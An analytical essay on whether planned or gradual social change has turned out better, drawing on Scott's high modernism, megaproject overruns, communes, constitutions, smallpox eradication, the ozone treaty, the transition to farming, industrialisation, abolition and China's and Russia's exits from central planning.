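Tanzania's president, Julius Nyerere, wanted scattered farming families to move into villages, where they would farm partly in common and the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water. Few moved by choice, so in 1973 he made the move compulsory. The political scientist James C. Scott reports in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials relocated at least five million people in about three years. They often lined up the new houses along a road, far from good fields, and put more than half of the villages on land too dry for permanent cultivation. Farmers who had known for years which crops grew best on each part of their land had to start again on unfamiliar ground.

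Tanzania's food production fell, and the country spent heavily on imported grain. Drought and a jump in oil prices came in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the damage the relocation caused. Schooling and literacy improved, and Tanzania had no famine close to the scale of China's.

Scott thinks the planners failed because they had a fixed picture of modern farming, with big farms, single crops, tractors and tidy villages, and held to it almost like a religious faith. He doesn't think they failed from being too scientific, since a scientist would have tried the plan in a few villages first and measured the harvest.

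Scott identifies four conditions behind the worst disasters of this kind. Officials simplify society so that they can count and manage it, for example with maps, censuses and standard plots. They have extreme confidence that experts can redesign human life. The state is authoritarian and willing to use force to carry out the design. The rest of society is too weak to resist. In the chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, Scott says that faith in expert design creates the desire to remake society, the modern state provides the means, and the weakness of everyone else leaves planners free to build.

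Simplification is harmless by itself. A passage reproduced in Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014) calls the tools for it unremarkable and says that welfare and freedom depend on them, since a state cannot pay pensions to people it has never counted. Scott chose cases that had gone badly, so they cannot show how often the four conditions end in disaster. But his account suggests that overconfident planners will do less damage in a country where people can vote, sue and complain.

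### How often public projects miss their forecasts

Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford has compiled a database of more than 16,000 large projects. Only 8.5 per cent met their original estimates of cost and time, and 0.5 per cent also delivered the forecast benefits, according to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023).

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) examines 2,062 public investments from 104 countries, the oldest from 1927. It compares the costs and benefits planners predicted when they decided to build with the actual construction costs and the benefits in each project's first year or so. On average, roads cost 24 per cent more than predicted, rail lines 40 per cent more, and dams 85 per cent more. Rail lines also attracted 34 per cent fewer passengers than predicted. The forecasts did not improve over the decades.

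A project that does worse than its forecast counts as a failure in these figures, but it may still be worth having. Suppose a railway is expected to cost 100 and bring benefits worth 140. With the average rail errors, it will cost 140 and bring benefits of about 92, and the country would have been better off without it. If planners had expected benefits of 300, the same errors would leave benefits of 198, still more than the cost of 140. Denmark's Great Belt bridge cost 45 per cent more than predicted but was still profitable because its benefits were 90 per cent higher than forecast. But in about 80 per cent of the investments, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs.

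The sample has biases in both directions. Owners of badly run projects often keep their figures private, which makes planners look better than they are. But governments tend to approve the proposals that look best on paper, and some look good only because of an honest mistake, so approved projects would tend to fall short of their forecasts even if the forecasters were unbiased. The choice of baseline also matters. In a reply to critics, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) insisted on measuring overruns consistently and keeping extreme cases in the data. About 18 per cent of computing projects overrun by more than half, and those overrun by 447 per cent on average, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget*.

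Some kinds of project do much better than others. The Lowy Institute's *Why big projects fail* places solar, wind, power lines and roads at the easy end of Flyvbjerg's range, and nuclear plants, Olympic Games, computing, hydropower and defence at the hard end. A separate study of energy projects from the Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025) found that more than 60 per cent went over budget, but that solar farms and power lines often finished early or below cost. Flyvbjerg attributes the difference to repetition. A solar farm has thousands of identical panels, so a crew that installs the first hundred badly can do better with the rest, whereas a nuclear plant may be the only one its builders ever attempt. The most reliable large plans resemble gradual change in that their builders can correct mistakes many times before the end.

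### Communes and constitutions

Nineteenth-century America had hundreds of communes, whose founders tried to redesign work, property, and sometimes marriage and child-rearing. Wilson (2015) reports in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5* that the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared how long they lasted and found that religious communes survived for 25.3 years on average and secular ones for 6.4. Communes based on the writings of social theorists did worst, with those that followed Robert Owen lasting 2.1 years on average and those that followed Charles Fourier 3.2.

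Sosis and Eric Bressler then looked for the reason by counting the sacrifices that each of 30 religious and 53 secular communes demanded, such as limits on diet, dress, sex, private property and contact with outsiders. People who accept such rules probably intend to stay and do their share, so strict communes should have fewer freeloaders. Stricter religious communes did last longer, but strictness made no difference among the secular ones.

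Religion itself may not have kept people together. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone*, followed 454 modern American communes and found no significant direct effect of religion on survival once they took other factors into account. Population, age and land ownership did matter.

All of these studies count a commune as a failure when it closes. This measure is crude, because a commune may close after giving its members five happy years, or survive for decades because its members have nowhere else to go. But communes tested designs for living on volunteers, most of whom could leave, and the communes based most directly on a theory of society usually closed within a few years. These failures also did very little harm to outsiders. Owen's followers gave up on their settlement at New Harmony, Indiana, after about two years, and life in the rest of the state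 went on as before.

Constitutions are also plans that people write in advance, though for government rather than daily life. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that only half last more than nineteen years. Many end very soon after they are adopted. An earlier Illinois News Bureau report on the same project, which covers some 760 constitutions since 1789, gives an average age of 16 years. A few unstable countries pull such averages down. In *How old is your constitution*, Nardi suspects the figure would be higher without Hispaniola, the island that Haiti shares with the Dominican Republic.

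Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as dead when a country replaces it without following the constitution's own amendment rules. Replacing a dictator's constitution with a democratic one in this way therefore counts as a death, although most people would call the change a success. Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire regularly so that the dead would not rule the living. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an earlier paper from the project, accepts that replacement is sometimes right but assumes that enduring constitutions are, on balance, better for democracy.

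The book finds that constitutions tend to last longer if they are detailed, if many groups took part in writing them, and if they are fairly easy to amend. The plans that lasted were therefore often ones that later generations could change.

### Rossi's iron law

The sociologist Peter Rossi spent decades evaluating American social programmes, most of which he wanted to succeed. Rossi (1987) concluded in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* that the expected net impact of any large programme is zero. Net impact is the difference between what happened to the participants and what would have happened anyway. If half the trainees in a job scheme find work, but half would have found work without it, the scheme has no net impact. Rossi added that the better the study, the more likely it was to find no net impact, because careful studies separate a programme's effects from its selection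 of people who were already about to improve.

*Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance* describes Rossi's law as humorous overstatement, and Rossi himself listed exceptions. He counted old-age pensions and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, among the spectacular successes. He noted that nobody had rigorously evaluated the pensions, since everyone could see that they raised old people's incomes. Evaluators mostly study programmes that people doubt, so their results make government look worse than it is.

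Later evidence supports a softer version of the law. Vital City's *When 'Can't Miss' Programs Fail* cites a review in which nine of ten large federal programmes had weak or no positive effects in randomised trials, which assign people to a programme by chance. Even admired, carefully managed programmes have since disappointed. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, agrees that failures far outnumber successes, but warns against treating every null result as a failure, since a trial with too few participants can easily miss a real but modest benefit.

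In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2019) divided each policy's value to its recipients by its net cost to the government, after allowing for later taxes and savings. A score of 1 means that recipients get a dollar of benefit for each dollar of net cost. Policies for adults generally scored between 0.5 and 2, but spending on the health and education of poor children averaged more than 5, and many such policies eventually paid for themselves. A trial that follows children for only two years would miss most of that return.

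Rossi also observed that programmes do worst when they try to change individuals, for instance by rehabilitating prisoners. Governments know much less about how to make a prisoner stop stealing than about how to send a cheque, and Rossi thought that many programmes failed because their designers misunderstood the problem from the start. Anyone who plans a whole way of life has to change many people in many ways.

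### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Rossi remarked that no social programme had ever worked as well as the smallpox vaccine. But someone had to distribute the vaccine, and smallpox was still infecting at least 10 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to eradicate it within ten years. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, about ten months after the deadline.

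The original plan for eradicating smallpox was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every affected country. In eastern Nigeria, in December 1966, a team under the American doctor William Foege did not have enough vaccine for this, so it searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each case. Transmission there stopped within months, although the team had vaccinated fewer than half of the inhabitants. The method spread to other countries, as Frank Fenner and colleagues describe in *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), the WHO's official history. It proved vital in India, where the disease had survived years of mass vaccination. Health workers went from house to house looking for cases and offered rewards to anyone who reported one.

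The historian Paul Greenough (1995) documented cases in South Asia in which smallpox eradication teams forced their way into homes and vaccinated people who resisted. Judged by its outcome, the eradication campaign is among the best things any government or agency has done, but parts of it would fail a process standard that forbids coercion.

The WHO had also tried to eradicate malaria, with far less success. Its programme, launched in 1955, relied mainly on spraying houses with insecticide, and mosquitoes became resistant. The WHO cleared the disease from a number of countries but gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Malaria was harder to eradicate than smallpox because people can carry it without visible symptoms, whereas smallpox marks its victims' faces and has no animal host. But D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox campaign, also thought the malaria programme had been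 too rigid, and he let national smallpox teams work out their own methods.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The first version required a cut of only about half by the end of the century, too little to solve the problem. But the treaty set up panels of scientists and engineers to report regularly on the atmosphere and on substitutes, and it let governments tighten the limits on listed chemicals without ratifying a new treaty each time. By 1992 the rich countries had agreed to end nearly all CFC production by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help with the cost, and limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave those countries a reason to join.

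Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals controlled under the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Manufacturers had replaced many CFCs with gases that don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat, so governments extended the treaty to cover those gases in 2016.

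Smallpox eradication and the Montreal Protocol each had a narrow target that anyone could check, the number of cases for one and the concentration of a gas for the other. The goal stayed fixed while people in the field changed the methods, and bad news reached someone who could act on it. In China, by contrast, the leaders refused to revise even the quotas. These two successes are as hand-picked as Scott's disasters, and the failure against malaria shows that a clear target does not guarantee success. Still, they show that large coordinated plans can succeed. It is also hard to see how separate adjustments would have done the same job, since a country that stopped vaccinating early, or kept making CFCs, would have put all the others at risk.

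### How far ahead planners can see

A plan can only be as good as the forecasts it depends on. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic predictions from 284 experts. Most of the predictions covered the next few years, and the experts did no better than simple formulas that projected recent trends.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023) later checked much longer forecasts, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances of nuclear weapons spreading to more countries and of national borders changing over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose these subjects because both change rarely, which gave the experts a reasonable chance of predicting them. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread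 of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Forecasts were less accurate over longer periods, and accuracy fell faster for borders than for nuclear weapons.

One plausible reason for the difference is that building a bomb takes years of visible preparation, while a state can break up in months. How well people can forecast 25 years ahead seems to depend heavily on the subject, and these subjects were relatively easy. Nobody has a comparable record of forecasts over a century.

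Physical processes can be predictable much further ahead. In a 2022 assessment for the United Nations, scientists projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover by about 2066, nearly eighty years after the Montreal Protocol. That forecast depends on how fast certain molecules break down and on governments keeping to the treaty, but not on what people in 2066 will believe, how they will earn a living or whom they will marry. The smallpox campaign needed even less foresight, because its staff could count cases every week and send vaccinators wherever they found new ones.

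A planner who designs a whole way of life has to predict how people will behave in it, which the ozone scientists did not have to do. Nyerere's officials had to know how millions of families would farm in places where they had never lived, and what they would do when the rain failed. The officials also had no single measure, like a count of smallpox cases, of how well life in the villages was going. Some designed ways of life have nevertheless lasted. The Hutterites, a Christian group who hold their property in common, have lived by rules from the sixteenth century, with interruptions. They divide a colony in two when it grows too large, and members who dislike the life can leave.

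## How has change that nobody planned turned out?

Most people today live in ways that nobody designed. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming should replace hunting and gathering, that states should grow, or that slavery should become common. He argues that no generation gets to choose the future while competition is strong or customs drift at random, although a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had a lasting influence. If he is right, most of history is evidence of how unplanned change turns out.

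Hanson argues in *No One Rules The World* that a change as big as farming could happen even if most people disliked it, because it is hard for individuals to act together. He says people who doubt this treat social outcomes as an average of what individuals want, and forget that difficulty. A band of foragers could refuse to farm, for example, but it could not stop its neighbours from farming, having more children and taking over the land.

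According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, David Graeber and David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that early societies ranged from extreme equality to slavery, and that people consciously chose their arrangements together. People may well have chosen their own community's customs this way, but villagers who agreed to plant barley were not choosing the empires and epidemics that came thousands of years later.

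Change is gradual, and not merely unplanned, only if people can react to earlier steps, and many foragers had little chance to. In *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025), Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues studied eastern Spain, Denmark and the Japanese island of Kyushu, where farming arrived mainly with incoming farmers. In their population model, farmers who start out outnumbered ten to one usually overtake the foragers within about 400 years. Foragers in the model die or leave the region, and the causes could include violence, disease and the loss of hunting land. Farming therefore spread partly because farmers came to outnumber foragers, whether or not the foragers preferred it.

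### What farming did to health

Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so archaeologists use the height of adult skeletons as a rough measure of childhood health. Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cite a review that found falling height in 14 analyses from several continents. Some exceptions come from places that took up wet-rice farming.

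Height also depends on genes. Many of Europe's first farmers descended from migrants, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* finds that the hunter-gatherers who lived there before them were genetically tall. So the farmers might have been shorter even if they ate just as well.

In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (2022), Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues tried to separate the two causes. They estimated the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their bones and compared each estimate with the height predicted from that person's DNA. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 centimetres shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time. A further correction for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.82 centimetres, which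 would appear by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The sample included only 23 foragers, and the DNA scores explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in height. The study is some evidence, though not conclusive, that early farmers had unhealthier childhoods.

The timing also suggests that farming alone was not to blame. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues (2023) traced height in and around Italy over 30,000 years. People had been getting shorter for millennia before farming arrived there about 8,100 years ago. The decline had already steepened by then, and height reached its lowest point about 6,500 years ago. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast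 Europe and found that growth there took some 6,000 years to recover.

The evidence on disease supports the pessimistic view more consistently. Wells and Stock describe increases in tuberculosis, tooth decay, gum disease and a group of infections related to syphilis among early farmers, who lived close together, near their animals and their own waste, and ate a narrower range of foods. These farmers were probably less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they seem to have lived about as long. In one comparison, average life expectancy was 21.6 years for hunter-gatherers and 24.9 for farmers, a difference that could easily be chance.

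### More people, and more hierarchy

Farming succeeded in one respect, since it produced far more people. Wells and Stock cite an estimate that average births per woman in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, rose from about 4.5 to 10. A similar but much smaller difference exists today among the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom still live mainly by foraging. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that settled Agta mothers, who farm more, have an average of 7.7 children, compared with 6.6 for mobile mothers.

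Settled life also seems to have brought more hierarchy. Holden Karnofsky reviewed research on the period from 10,000 BCE to 1800 in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?* He found mentions of slavery among foragers only where they had settled in one place, as on the northwest coast of North America. Most early farming states had slaves. He also guesses that violent deaths roughly doubled when people settled, and he found no clear benefit for the average person at the time. His argument assumes that most earlier foragers were mobile and fairly equal, which he considers likely but cannot show.

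House sizes suggest that inequality came later than this account implies. In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) compared house sizes within settlements during the 2,000 years before and after crops became common, and found no reliable increase in inequality. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* describes earlier research in which inequality in Europe and Asia began to rise only about 2,500 years after farming started. House sizes can miss some kinds of domination, such as slavery when slaves live in their owners' houses. But if the delay was real, the first farmers could not have corrected the mistake, because its effects appeared about a hundred generations after they died.

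Not every hierarchy began with farming. In *The economics of early inequality*, Dow and Reed (2023) argue that when foragers first settled down, groups on good land began to exclude outsiders, sometimes by force.

### Why better techniques left people poor

After people took up farming, they invented ploughs, irrigation, wheels and iron tools, but such inventions did little for ordinary living standards. In 1798 the English clergyman Thomas Malthus argued that this was because better techniques produce more food, well-fed people have more children who survive, and the extra people then have to share the same land.

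*From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany from 1730 to 1870, sets out the standard equations. Leaving out random shocks, they are

w = α − βp  
b = c₁ + γw  
d = c₂ − δw

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, p is the logarithm of the population, and α is the level of technology. A larger population lowers wages by an amount that depends on β. The birth rate b rises with wages and the death rate d falls with them, while c₁ and c₂ stand for everything else that affects births and deaths.

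Population stops changing when births equal deaths. Setting b equal to d gives the wage at which this happens:

w* = (c₂ − c₁) / (γ + δ)

Technology does not appear in this formula. Suppose β is 0.5 and a new plough raises wages by 10 per cent. Families then grow until the population is 21 per cent larger and the wage is back where it began.

The formula also implies that anything that makes people die more often at a given wage raises c₂, and so raises the wage in the long run. English labourers did earn much more after the Black Death killed a large part of the population. By the same logic, cleaner water would save lives at first but eventually make everyone poorer.

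As with Alexander's fish farms, this trap does not require anyone to act foolishly or cruelly. A couple who have another child lower everyone else's wages by an amount too small to notice. Many such decisions, each sensible for the family that made it, kept most people near subsistence.

The Malthusian trap was weaker in practice than Malthus's followers often claimed. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870. They found that population growth pushed wages down so weakly that they could stay away from their long-run level for long periods. But productivity did not grow before 1600. It then grew by about 2 per cent a decade until 1800, and by about 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Even then, rapid population growth kept wages stagnant for a long time, so several generations of workers gained little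 from the early Industrial Revolution.

People escaped the trap because production eventually grew faster than population, and because richer families began to have fewer children, whereas the model assumes they have more. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1960s and have a little over two now.

### Two centuries of industry

The figures for the early nineteenth century are reconstructed from patchy records, but the gains since then are so large that no plausible error could explain them.

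| Worldwide | Early 1800s | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Children who die before age five | about 43% | 3.7% (2023) |
| Life expectancy at birth | about 29 years | 73 years (2023) |
| People in extreme poverty | about 76% | about 10% (2025) |

The early figure for child deaths comes from the Gapminder foundation, and the early figure for life expectancy comes from the historian James Riley. The recent figures for both are United Nations estimates. The economist Michail Moatsos estimated poverty in 1820 by how many people could not afford enough food, a little heating and minimal housing. The recent poverty figure uses the World Bank's current line of three dollars a day, so the two poverty figures are only roughly comparable.

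At the death rates of 1800, more than 50 million of the children born each year would die before they were five, but fewer than 5 million now do. About 800 million people live in extreme poverty today, roughly as many as in 1820, but they are a much smaller percentage of the population because it has grown about eightfold.

In *Has life gotten better?*, Karnofsky reviewed a large collection of charts for this period and listed those relevant to quality of life, including the unfavourable ones. Where he found data, hunger and working hours fell, literacy rose, and the treatment of women improved. Suicide rates and most measures of mental illness were roughly flat, while obesity and deaths from drugs rose. He found no good long-run data on job satisfaction or on whether people find their lives meaningful.

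Unplanned change produced only part of these gains. No government set out to create an industrial economy in eighteenth-century Britain, but governments later built sewers, ran schools and made vaccination compulsory. Economists still disagree about how much such measures contributed. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) attributed nearly half of the fall in deaths in large American cities in the early twentieth century to filtered and chlorinated water. Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees (2022) re-examined the question with corrected data and found much smaller effects.

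### Climate change and industrial animal farming

Industry also caused harms that nobody intended. Air pollution, much of it from burning fuel, contributes to about 8 million deaths a year, according to the Health Effects Institute. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere has risen from about 280 parts per million before industry to more than 420, and human activity has warmed the planet by about 1.4°C. The United Nations Environment Programme projected in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century.

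The World Health Organization expects climate change to cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, which is small compared with the tens of millions of children who now survive each year. But the estimate covers only a few causes of death, such as malaria, heat and poor nutrition, and leaves out wars, most economic damage and the chance of much greater warming. Markets also aren't the only source of greenhouse gas emissions, since the Soviet Union and China burned vast amounts of coal under central plans. Climate change is therefore less useful for comparing planned and unplanned change than people sometimes suppose.

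Animal farming became industrial through small steps, one of them an accident. In 1923 Cecile Steele, who kept hens in Delaware, ordered 50 chicks and received 500. She raised them in a shed, sold the survivors for meat at a good profit, and ordered 1,000 the next year. Neighbours copied her. Later farmers added vitamins that let birds live indoors all year, and breeders selected the chickens that grew fastest. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) gave the same feed to breeds from 1957 and 2005. At eight weeks the older breed weighed about 0.9 kilograms and the newer one 4.2.

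Chicken became cheap, which was a success by the measures that farmers and shoppers could see, but the birds did much worse. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined more than 50,000 British meat chickens shortly before slaughter and found that over a quarter walked poorly. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens and most from industrial farms. Fish farms kill roughly 100 billion fish a year.

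Trial and error gave farmers no reason to correct this, because chickens cannot complain, leave or buy from someone else. A lame bird costs the farmer money only if it dies or loses weight. Some improvements came from law, such as the European Union's ban on the barest cages for laying hens, which took effect in 2012. Customs can matter too. A commenter replying to Garfinkel observes that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, so technology does not fully determine how many animals people raise for food.

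### Who ended slavery?

Slavery is the hardest large case to classify as planned or unplanned. Between about 1500 and 1870, traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound for the Americas. Governments licensed and protected the trade, but it grew through thousands of separate voyages and sales, in response to demand for sugar, tobacco and cotton. New technology could make slavery worse. After Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 made it cheap to clean cotton, planters expanded across the American South, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

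The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery largely because its sugar colonies had become less valuable to an industrial economy. If so, abolition resulted largely from economic adjustment. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave trade was still profitable and growing when Parliament banned it in 1807. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that Britain's campaign against the trade cost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, which is hard to explain as self-interest.

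The pressure on Parliament came from many places. In 1792 some 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade, and several hundred thousand gave up slave-grown sugar. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791, won their freedom and founded a state. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 helped convince British politicians that slavery could not last. No single authority directed all this. Historians still debate how far the new economy had changed people's moral views.

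Yet the final step in ending slavery was usually deliberate. The British act of 1833 specified an outcome in advance, set a timetable, and paid slave owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending. The United States did so by war and a constitutional amendment. In Brazil, by contrast, thousands of enslaved people were walking off the plantations before parliament abolished slavery in 1888.

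A defender of gradual change can fairly say that petitions, boycotts and revolts are the kind of scattered reaction that corrects mistakes. But anyone who credits gradual change with abolition for that reason must also blame it for the three centuries in which the slave trade grew. It would be inconsistent to blame governments for the trade and credit ordinary people with ending it, or the reverse. Abolition also depended on states that could force owners to obey.

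### Does the record come out positive?

Karnofsky attempts an overall answer in the essay that opens his series, *Has Life Gotten Better?*. He guesses that life got noticeably worse for the average person when farming began, and he is very unsure how it changed over the following millennia. He thinks life improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution and is now better than it has ever been.

Karnofsky illustrates this with a chart of quality of life over the past 300,000 years, but the chart is weak evidence for the early part of that period. It mostly shows the logarithm of income per person. To reflect the advantages of mobile, equal societies, he treated living in one as equivalent to having four times the income, and assumed that three-quarters of people lived that way before farming. This bonus produces the drop at the start of farming. He calls its size somewhat arbitrary and says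 he wanted to keep the earlier era solidly below the present. World income per person has risen more than tenfold since 1800, so a fourfold bonus could not have put foragers ahead of people today, though a twentyfold bonus might have.

The rest of his answer does not depend on the chart. Evidence from skeletons and disease gives moderate support to the view that life got worse with farming, and the fall in child deaths is by itself strong evidence that life has improved since 1800. Foragers also lost a very large share of their children, so it is hard to believe that their lives were better on average than lives today, however free or sociable they were.

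Someone who cares about total rather than average welfare may judge farming differently. The world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and about 1 billion in 1800. If each life in 1800 was half as good as a forager's, the world still contained 125 times as much welfare. This assumes that the farmers' lives were worth living. If many were worse than no life at all, adding more of them made the world worse.

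The record on freedom is mixed even for the industrial era. Legal slavery has disappeared and women have gained rights almost everywhere, but the V-Dem Institute estimates that 72 per cent of people lived under autocratic governments in 2024. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) argues that industry may have helped democracy spread by making workers valuable, and that automation could reverse this. He thinks it more likely than not that dictatorship will again become the normal form of government.

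Counting animals could reverse the verdict. Karnofsky calls factory farming a massive negative development, but he leaves animals out of his chart because he finds the combined picture too hard to judge. At any moment, there are about three chickens alive for every person. A reader who thinks a chicken's suffering matters even a tenth as much as a person's would have to ask whether two centuries of human progress outweigh the suffering of chickens. Simard points out in a comment on the series that a society that most valued piety or farm animals would have measured different things.

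The choice of period matters as much as the choice of measure. Karnofsky counted 73 charts in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that argues the world has improved, and only six begin before 1700. An observer in 1700 with good records of the previous ten thousand years could have concluded that unplanned change reliably produces more people, larger buildings and stronger rulers, but does little for the average person. Almost all the evidence against that conclusion comes from the last two or three centuries, when states were also planning more than ever before.

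## What do direct comparisons of gradual and planned change show?

Markets and government planning both expanded during the two centuries in which living standards rose most, so researchers can't use the long record to separate their effects. A better test is to compare places that changed in different ways at about the same time. China and Russia left central planning at different speeds, and French armies imposed new laws on some German territories but not others. In Tanzania, planners laid out streets for some new neighbourhoods while others nearby grew without planned streets.

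### Leaving central planning

In 1978, eighteen families in Xiaogang, a poor village in eastern China, secretly divided their commune's fields. Each family would deliver its share of the state's grain quota and keep whatever else it grew. The village's harvest rose, provincial officials let the practice spread, and by the end of 1983 nearly all rural households farmed this way. China's grain harvest grew by a third between 1978 and 1984. The economist Justin Yifu Lin (1992) attributed about half of the growth in crop output in those years to the switch to household farming.

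Industry was harder to change piece by piece, because factories relied on each other for supplies at low official prices. From the mid-1980s the government used dual-track pricing. A producer still had to deliver its planned quota at the official price, but could sell anything beyond the quota for whatever buyers would pay.

Suppose a mine must deliver 100 tonnes of coal to a factory at 30 yuan a tonne, and coal would fetch 80 on the open market. If the government frees all prices at once, the factory pays 5,000 yuan more and may have to close. With two tracks, the factory still gets its 100 tonnes at 30. The mine earns 80 for each extra tonne, as it would in a free market, so it has the same reason to dig more. *Reform Without Losers* describes this arrangement as a hidden lump-sum payment to the people whom reform would otherwise hurt.

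The factory can also resell its coal. If burning a tonne brings in only 50 yuan, the factory profits by 20 yuan if it uses the coal and by 50 if it sells it to someone who needs it more. But an official with access to planned coal could make the same profit without producing anything. In *Chinese Transition Paths*, Bramall traces much of China's present wealth inequality to people who bought at the state price and sold at the market price.

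The system also needs a strong state. In Lau, Qian and Roland's *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*, its success depends on producers being able to fulfil the plan and the government continuing to enforce it. Che and Facchini found in *Dual Track Reforms* that it can waste resources or leave some people worse off if the government controls prices but not quantities. Something like this happened in the Soviet Union in the late 1980s, when Mikhail Gorbachev gave managers more freedom but kept most official prices. Many firms stopped delivering to their usual customers and sold or bartered their goods elsewhere, and shortages got worse.

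In January 1992 the new Russian government freed most prices at once, and consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year. It then privatised thousands of firms within two and a half years. Poland had freed most of its prices two years earlier.

| | China | Russia | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reforms | Step by step from 1978 | Rapid, from January 1992 | Rapid, from January 1990 |
| Output | Grew about 2.6-fold from 1978 to 1988 | Fell about 40% from 1991 to 1998 | Fell about 18% by 1991, passed its 1989 level in 1996 |
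| Life expectancy | Rose from about 68 to 69 between 1981 and 1990 | Fell from about 63.5 to 57.5 for men between 1991 and 1994 | Rose from about 66 to 69 for men between 1991 and 1999 |

Russia probably had millions of extra deaths in the 1990s, but it is unclear how many were due to economic reform. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) linked mass privatisation to a rise of about 13 per cent in deaths among working-age men across the former communist countries. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that the link disappeared after modest changes to the method. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) attributed a large share of the Russian deaths to the end of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, which had kept many heavy drinkers alive for a few more years. Men's life expectancy also fell by about four years in Belarus, which reformed slowly, so the speed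 of reform alone can't explain the deaths.

### Why economists disagree about the cause

In *Structural and Institutional Factors in the Transition to the Market Economy*, Cornia and Popov contrast the deep recession in most of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union with the faster growth that followed reform in China and Vietnam. Many people concluded that gradual reform works better.

The economist Jeffrey Sachs, who advised the Polish and Russian governments, disagreed. In *Structural Factors in the Economic Reforms of China*, Sachs, Woo and colleagues (1994) argued that the countries had different results mainly because their economies started out different. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, and many could move to new rural factories without any old factory closing. In Russia only about one worker in seven farmed. Nearly everyone else already had a state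 job, often in an industry whose products few people would buy at full cost, so new firms had to draw workers away from old ones that the state still subsidised. In *Reforms in Eastern Europe and the Former Soviet Union*, Sachs went further, arguing that East Asian gradualism could not have worked there and had in fact failed.

Vietnam, like China, was a country of small farmers, but in 1989 it freed most prices about as suddenly as Poland did, and its output kept growing. Sachs and Woo's explanation predicts this result, which counts against the view that China succeeded because it freed prices slowly.

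Gérard Roland put more weight on the order of reforms. His work with Dewatripont showed how an early success can win support for later steps, and he thought China had begun with changes that benefited many people and postponed the painful ones. Vladimir Popov compared the former communist countries and found that the speed at which they freed prices explained little of the fall in output. He attributed more of it to how distorted each economy had been and whether the state could still collect taxes and enforce contracts. Fan and Woo (2009), in *The Parallel Partial Progression (PPP) Approach to Institutional Transformation in Transition Economies*, reject the idea that China found the correct sequence. They think it matters more that reforms in different areas fit together at each stage.

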